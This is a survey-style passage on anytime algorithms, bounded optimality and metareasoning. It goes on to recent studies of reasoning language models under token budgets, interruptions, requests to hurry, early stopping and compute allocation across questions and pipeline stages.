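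They tried this on a simulated sorter with letters arriving at random and 40 networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds and became more accurate with running time according to an assumed formula. Both the best sequence and the best single network, each with the option of rejecting a letter, performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7 percent better than the single network with no extra computing power. It also coped better as arrival times became more variable. The rule of thumb of choosing a network that would finish before the next letter 90 percent of the time did poorly when letters came fast, and choosing one that would finish half the time did poorly when they came slowly. The 7 percent gain depends on the assumed accuracy formula, so a real sorter might gain more or less.

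The designer also needs to know each rule's quality. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ. These bounds hold with high probability for certain kinds of rules, given enough training examples.

### One program for any deadline

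A program that is exactly bounded-optimal may no longer be so if the processor is slightly faster or the deadline changes. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k, the same for every rival, such that the program does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as the rival does on the original machine. In the version they mainly use, the comparison is between worst cases and has to hold in every environment above a certain complexity. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they judge a sorting algorithm by how its running time grows. Russell and Subramanian prove that this ordinary notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of theirs.

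The slack has to come from a faster machine because extra running time would change the problem. Giving the mail sorter four times as long for each letter would mean slowing the arrival of the mail.

A universal program is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the time pressure, as long as the ranking of the possible actions stays the same. To build one, Russell and Subramanian reuse the doubling schedule, and in each run they use the best program for a fixed deadline of that length. None of the three rules above finishes within 1 second. The two-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the seven-second rule is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the two-second rule twice and then the seven-second rule.

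On a machine four times as fast, these runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine reaches quality 0.2 at 2 seconds and 0.5 at 7 seconds, so the universal program never has a worse result. The expected values for the deadline that falls at random within 10 seconds show how much the faster machine contributes to this.

| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
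|---|---|---|
| Best program for this deadline and machine | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |

On the same machine, the universal program does worse than the one designed for the deadline. The difference is large on the original machine, where the seven-second rule would finish at 11 seconds, which is always too late, and small on the fast machine, where there is nearly always time for the best rule.

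In the mail-sorting comparison, Russell and Subramanian report that the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the best sequence for each distribution of arrival times, across the range they tried. But they ran the universal program on a machine four times as fast. The result confirms that fourfold speed makes up for not knowing the deadline, but it is no reason to prefer the universal program when both run on the same machine. If the programs for the individual deadlines are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the required speed-up is four times the largest speed-up that any of them needs.

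A universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If each second instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, there is no signal, and the best time to stop depends on that amount. The designer therefore supplies an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach, and the universal program stops as soon as it reaches that level. At a loss of 0.05 per second, the level is 0.7. The universal program reaches it after 2.75 seconds on the fast machine, while the specialised program takes 7 seconds on the original one. The universal program thus still needs one number that depends on the time pressure. Russell and Subramanian leave aside deadlines that arrive without a signal, such as when a rival publishes a result that a scientist is still polishing.

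They expected universal programs to serve as parts of larger systems. Running a compiled system, such as the repair system, on the doubling schedule makes the whole system universal. The designer can therefore choose the structure separately from the division of time. The guarantee covers only combinations of the given components, so a system built from different components might do better.

### Controlling the algorithms one has

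Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they presented only very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the designer has more programs to choose from. Zilberstein argued in 2008 that bounded optimality is a precise standard but that designers can rarely attain it. He therefore proposed a rival approach, in which an agent takes its algorithms as given and controls them optimally. For a single anytime algorithm, this means deciding when to stop it.

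The decision depends on the value of computation, the expected gain in utility from one more step of computing, less the cost of the time it takes. Zilberstein's rule is to stop when this value turns negative. If the current answer has quality q at time t, and U(q, t) is the utility of acting on it, the value of another second is

Σ Pr(q′ | q) U(q′, t + 1) − U(q, t),

where the sum runs over the qualities q′ that the answer might have a second later. The agent can recalculate this as it runs, instead of fixing its stopping time in advance.

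Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, prove that looking one step ahead is optimal under two conditions. The calculation must take negligible time, and once another step is not worth taking, no later step can be worth taking. The second condition holds, for example, if expected gains never grow as the answer improves and each further second reduces utility by at least as much as the one before.

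The repair system violates the second condition because its compiled profile gains nothing in the first second. Suppose a successful repair is worth 1, each second of delay subtracts 0.05, and a controller chooses the run length by adding one second at a time. The first second would lose 0.05 and gain nothing, so the controller stops immediately with no repair. A six-second run would succeed with probability 0.56, for a net value of 0.26, the highest of any run length. Looking two seconds ahead is enough here, since two seconds gain 0.20 and lose 0.10 to delay, but a system with a longer flat stretch would require looking further ahead. The problem also occurs in practice. Hansen and Zilberstein cite an algorithm for probabilistic inference whose expected improvement is flat in the near term and substantial later.

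Their own solution accounts for all the later decisions. Working backwards from the longest permitted running time, it compares the utility of stopping with the expected value of continuing and then deciding well. This produces a table of the better choice for every combination of time and quality. The designer computes the table in advance, so the agent only has to look up the entry for its current time and quality.

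Checking progress may take up computing time, since the agent may have to stop and assess its current answer. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore let the table specify how long to run and whether to check or simply stop at the end of that time. Suppose a route planner has a route worth 0.4, and each second it has a one-in-five chance of finding a route worth 0.8, which cannot be improved. Each second lowers the net value by 0.02, and each check lowers it by another 0.02. Checking every second gives an average net value of 0.60, and running for the best fixed time, seven seconds, with no checks gives 0.58. The best policy is to check every three seconds, which gives 0.64.

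The table is optimal only if the program can observe the quality of its current answer and that quality contains everything relevant to predicting later progress. In the travelling-salesman problem, the program knows the length of its current tour but usually not the length of the shortest one. If its current tour has length 260, large gains are possible when the shortest tour is 100, but almost none when it is 250. Some systems instead use a bound on the remaining error, which is easier to observe but less informative.

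Zilberstein concedes that a poor algorithm can perform badly even under optimal control. If the repair system's diagnosis component found the right fault at most 30 percent of the time, however long it ran, no division of time or stopping rule could raise the success rate above 23 percent.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, still holds that the choice must be among programs. He argues that it makes no sense to tell an agent with limited computing power to take the rational action when it can't calculate which action that is. A designer can ask only which configuration will do best on average over the decisions the agent will face. But Russell also recommends metareasoning, in which the agent estimates which computations will improve its decision fastest and does those first, and he describes using it to control search in game-playing programs. A program that controls its own computing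 in this way is one candidate for the bounded-optimal program. By Russell's standard, though, the repair system with the weak diagnosis component falls short if its machine could run a better one, however well it uses its time.

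## Reasoning language models as anytime algorithms

Russell and Subramanian knew how long each of the mail sorter's rules took and how good its recommendations were. Nobody knows this in advance for a reasoning language model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its answers tend to improve as it writes more. Researchers have therefore begun to treat such models as anytime algorithms, measuring computing time in tokens instead of seconds. They stop the reasoning after a set number of tokens, make the model answer from what it has written so far, and score the answer. Repeating this over many problems and token budgets gives a performance profile.

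Most of the models in these experiments are small or were released in 2025 or earlier. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Does more reasoning give better answers?

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) measured profiles for seven models: xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. One task was planning a trip through several cities with fixed dates and limited flights, scored by the share of constraints the plan met. The others were AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Budgets ran from 100 to 800 tokens for the trips and from 200 to 1,600 for the other tasks.

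Grok-3 did better with more tokens. Its trip plans met 74.7 percent of the constraints at the largest budget, against an average of 66.8 percent over all budgets, and its AIME score was 24.0 percent at the largest budget, against an average of 11.1 percent. But GPT-oss-120B scored 32.0 percent on AIME at the largest budget, against an average of 43.9 percent, and it showed a similar drop on GPQA. So more reasoning made its answers worse over part of the range. Zilberstein's travelling-salesman program cannot get worse with more time because it accepts only improvements.

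Zhang and colleagues, who cite Dean and Boddy, condense each profile into one number, the Anytime Index. The index is the area under the curve of quality against budget, divided by what that area would be if quality were at its best level throughout. A model that improves early gets a higher index than one that improves late. The index uses the best quality reached so far at each budget, so it does not show any decline in the model's own curve. A user could get that best quality by keeping the answer from the best earlier cut-off.

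The same team raised the curves without retraining the models. They added pairs of equally long reasoning samples to the prompt, each with one sample that had led to a good answer and one that had led to a bad answer. This raised GPT-oss-120B's average index over the three tasks from 54.7 to 65.8 percent. The other six models gained 1.1 to 4.0 points.

Training can also raise the curve. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes those with the right final answer more likely. The reward depends only on the answer after the full reasoning, so the model isn't rewarded for having a good answer ready earlier. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward. Its system, AnytimeReasoner, treats the token budget as a random draw from a chosen distribution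 and works as follows.

1. The model writes eight lines of reasoning for a mathematics problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long.
2. The program cuts each line at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the model gives four short answers from each of the resulting pieces.
3. The program averages the scores at each budget, weights each average by the probability of that budget, and adds them up.
4. It then adjusts the model, giving most of the credit to the reasoning that led to the first correct answer.

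Suppose all four budgets are equally likely. A line of reasoning that gives the right answer from 4,000 tokens onwards earns 0.75, and one that reaches it only at 8,000 earns 0.25. The usual method would reward both equally. Qi and colleagues cite Dean and Boddy, and Zilberstein and Russell, for the idea of an anytime algorithm. Their reward has the same form as the value of a mail-sorting program under a stochastic deadline, though they do not make this comparison. The model never learns its budget in advance, so the training aims to produce an interruptible algorithm rather than a contract algorithm.

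Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. It beat the same model trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, at every budget. But a version that put all the weight on the 8,000-token budget also beat GRPO at every budget. They attribute that gain to two other changes, separate training for the short answers and a less noisy way of assigning credit. So random budgets explain only part of the improvement, mostly at small budgets. On a model with seven billion parameters, the gain in average accuracy across the four budgets reached about 5 percentage points, but accuracy at the full budget varied too much during training to show a steady advantage.

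### Stopping a model and hurrying it

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer at once when a user interrupts them. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and were repeated on GPT-oss-120B, Nemotron-3-Nano and two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The tasks were programming problems and mathematics problems from grade-school level to AIME. Wu and colleagues let each model finish its reasoning, then went back and interrupted it at points between 10 and 90 percent of the full length.

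In a hard stop, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning and made it answer. They cite Dean and Boddy for this scenario, and later stops mostly gave better answers, as the theory requires. When they grouped AIME problems by the length of the uninterrupted reasoning, stops made the most difference on problems of medium difficulty. For most models, stops hardly mattered on the easiest problems, and accuracy on the hardest ones was low even without them.

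After an early stop on a hard problem, however, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times as long as usual. When Wu and colleagues also forced the model to begin its answer with the final result, mathematics answers became shorter but less accurate, and in programming tasks the models often kept reasoning in the code comments. A profile that counts only the tokens before the stop therefore understates the computation used for each answer. This could affect Zhang and colleagues' curves, whose budgets count only the original reasoning. Qi and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for extra reasoning.

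Wu and colleagues instead told the model to hurry, inserting a request such as "Please answer faster" and letting it continue. On easy problems this usually saved tokens with little loss of accuracy. On harder ones, some models dropped their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count a case if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1 percent of the space it has left. On AIME, GPT-oss-20B panicked in 30.5 percent of cases when the request came 30 percent of the way through, and in 4.6 percent when it came at 90 percent. Qwen3-8B panicked in only 3.8 percent of cases at the 30 percent point. The larger GPT-oss-120B panicked more often than GPT-oss-20B. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percent on the harder tasks.

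A request to hurry leaves a model time to continue but doesn't specify how much, so it is neither an interruption nor a contract in the older theory's terms. A model that responds as if it had to stop immediately wastes the time the user was still willing to give.

Dean and Boddy's robot also had to revise its plans when new objects appeared. Wu and colleagues tested a similar situation by correcting the problem statement while the model was reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late, often because the model treated the correction as suspect and kept solving the original problem. Adding a sentence, written as if by the model, confirming that the correction came from the user solved this on the easier mathematics problems but only partly on AIME and programming problems.

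Wu and colleagues could not run these tests properly on closed models, whose providers do not let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. As a substitute, they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer. The same failures appeared, but this is weak evidence about how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

### Going on after the answer

If nobody interrupts a reasoning model, it determines when to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the first step at which the correct answer appears in the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B and two 1.5B models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In more than half of the samples, the model continued well past that step. In one example, it reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

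Some of that extra reasoning may be useful. Huang and colleagues could recognise the first correct answer because they had the answer key. The model doesn't have one, so some checking may be worth the extra computation. Huang and colleagues could also shorten the reasoning a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy, which is better evidence of waste.

The method extends each of several partial lines of reasoning in several ways, then keeps those to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token. It stops when the model finishes one of the lines it has kept. On 100 of the MATH-500 problems, an early version raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7B distilled model from 84 to 92 percent and cut the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. Those counts exclude discarded lines, so they understate the total computation.

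To avoid running the search every time, Huang and colleagues used it during training to generate two of the eight solutions to each problem. Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2025 then fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, and its accuracy fell from 67.3 to 66.6 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the same accuracy with 13,981 tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop, but they directly show only that a model's own probabilities can identify short, accurate lines of reasoning that ordinary sampling tends to miss.

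*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt based on the value of computation, an idea which it took from a 1991 paper by Russell and Eric Wefald. Its training method rewards a line of reasoning for how much it raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and subtracts a fixed penalty for each token. The method samples four lines of reasoning per question and trains the model on those with above-average reward.

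With this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5 percent on four sets of science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, using 146 tokens of reasoning, compared with 61.9 percent and 215 tokens for an established method that rewards only correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar saving, and both models wrote less on questions they could already answer without reasoning. But De Sabbata and colleagues use the correct answer to calculate the value of a whole line of reasoning after the model has written it, whereas Zilberstein's controller estimates the value of the next step before taking it. The trained model makes no such explicit estimate, and can only have learned habits that tend to save tokens.

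### Rationing tokens in an exam

Stopping at the right time matters more when several questions share one budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with visible point values and one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. Models could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 7B and 14B, Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B, and preview versions of the much larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

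The models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom, and the points stated for each question hardly affected the order. The correlation between a question's position in the exam and its position in the model's working order was 0.68, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens spent with place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
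| Correlation of tokens spent with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of questions given substantial work (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 only) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split of the tokens | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The comparison in the last row gives each question a separate prompt and an equal share of the tokens. With 20 questions, all seven models did worse when they divided the tokens themselves than in this comparison. Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with one another, so poor division of the tokens may not explain the whole gap.

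Fan and colleagues point out that choosing questions in this way resembles a knapsack problem, with tokens as the weights and points as the values. To see which questions were worth attempting, they let each model try every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token, giving no value to any that the model still got wrong. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions the models chose matched the top of this ranking no better than chance. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed even with the 40,960-token limit.

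When the easiest questions carried the most points, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 points lower on average if the hardest questions came first. Telling models to plan their effort helped them reach more questions. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54 percent of the questions instead of 40 percent. But they still mostly followed the order of the exam and gave little weight to the points each question carried.

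Fan and colleagues cite Russell and Wefald's work on metareasoning. One can also compare the exam with Dean and Boddy's deliberation scheduling, although the exam is harder in that the model has to estimate how long each question will take, whereas their scheduler starts with a profile for every object on the belt.

A separate program can instead decide how much computing each question gets. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, let a model answer each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and take the most common answer. They first measured how accuracy rose with the number of answers for each of 200 competition problems. Their program then picks, for each question, the number of answers that gives the highest accuracy after subtracting a penalty for each answer. It adjusts the penalty until the average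 computing used fits the budget. Because the penalty per answer is the same for every question, computing goes to the questions where it raises accuracy most, much as in Dean and Boddy's scheduler.

Measuring a new question's curve would take more computation than answering it, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the choice from features such as the question's length and a quick first pass by the model. With DeepSeek-V3 and a budget of three answers per question, accuracy was 57.5 percent with the classifier's choices, 53.4 percent with random choices, and 58.6 percent with choices based on the measured curves. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar gains. A rough forecast of the profiles was therefore enough to get most of the benefit. Zhai and colleagues did not test whether the approach works for a shared limit on reasoning tokens.

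### Dividing compute among stages

Many systems use one model's output as the input to another. In *AgentTTS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) study tasks such as finding relevant documents and then answering a question from them. For each stage, a designer chooses a model and the number of outputs it should generate, which the same model then merges into one. The paper measures computation in arithmetic operations, so a designer can weigh one run of a 70B model against many runs of a 3B model.

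For answering questions from retrieved documents, Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of computation at three levels of retrieval quality. With good retrieval, Llama-3 8B did best with about 10 samples. With middling retrieval it needed about 20, and with poor retrieval it was still improving at 90. These curves closely resemble a conditional performance profile, with retrieval in place of diagnosis and answering in place of therapy, though Wang and colleagues do not refer to anytime algorithms.

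Wang and colleagues search for the best division by trial and error rather than calculating it from the curves. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, proposes a model and a budget for each stage, the system runs the combination on 50 training examples, and o3-mini uses the score to decide what to propose next. Its prompts include general lessons from the curves, for instance that extra samples eventually stop helping. Wang and colleagues allowed 50 trials on each of six datasets, covering question answering, task automation and software development, with models from 3B to 72B across the stages. On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, AgentTTS found the best known combination in 2.5 hours, against 8.3 for the fastest rival method. It then scored 72 percent on new questions, against 70 for the best rivals. On the other five datasets, it only matched the best rival's final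 score, so its main advantage was a faster search.

Compilation would use profiles of the separate stages to calculate, for every total budget, the division that AgentTTS looks for by trial. Local compilation requires that better retrieval lead to better answers, and it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Too many samples sometimes reduced accuracy, but a designer can leave part of the budget unused. A harder problem is that a single score for retrieval may omit information that matters to the next stage, such as which necessary fact is missing.

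Measuring the profiles also takes computation. Suppose a task has three stages with 100 possible settings each, or a million combinations. Measuring the first stage once per setting, and the other two once per setting at each of three levels of input quality, would take 700 single-stage measurements. Fifty trials of the whole system would take at most 150 stage runs, but the search for the best combination would cover only one total budget. Wang and colleagues ran separate searches for low, medium and high budgets. For a system with a fixed budget, trial and error therefore probably takes less computation. Compilation becomes more attractive if the budget changes often, or if the designer can reuse the measured stages in other systems, as Zilberstein and Russell did with their library of profiles.
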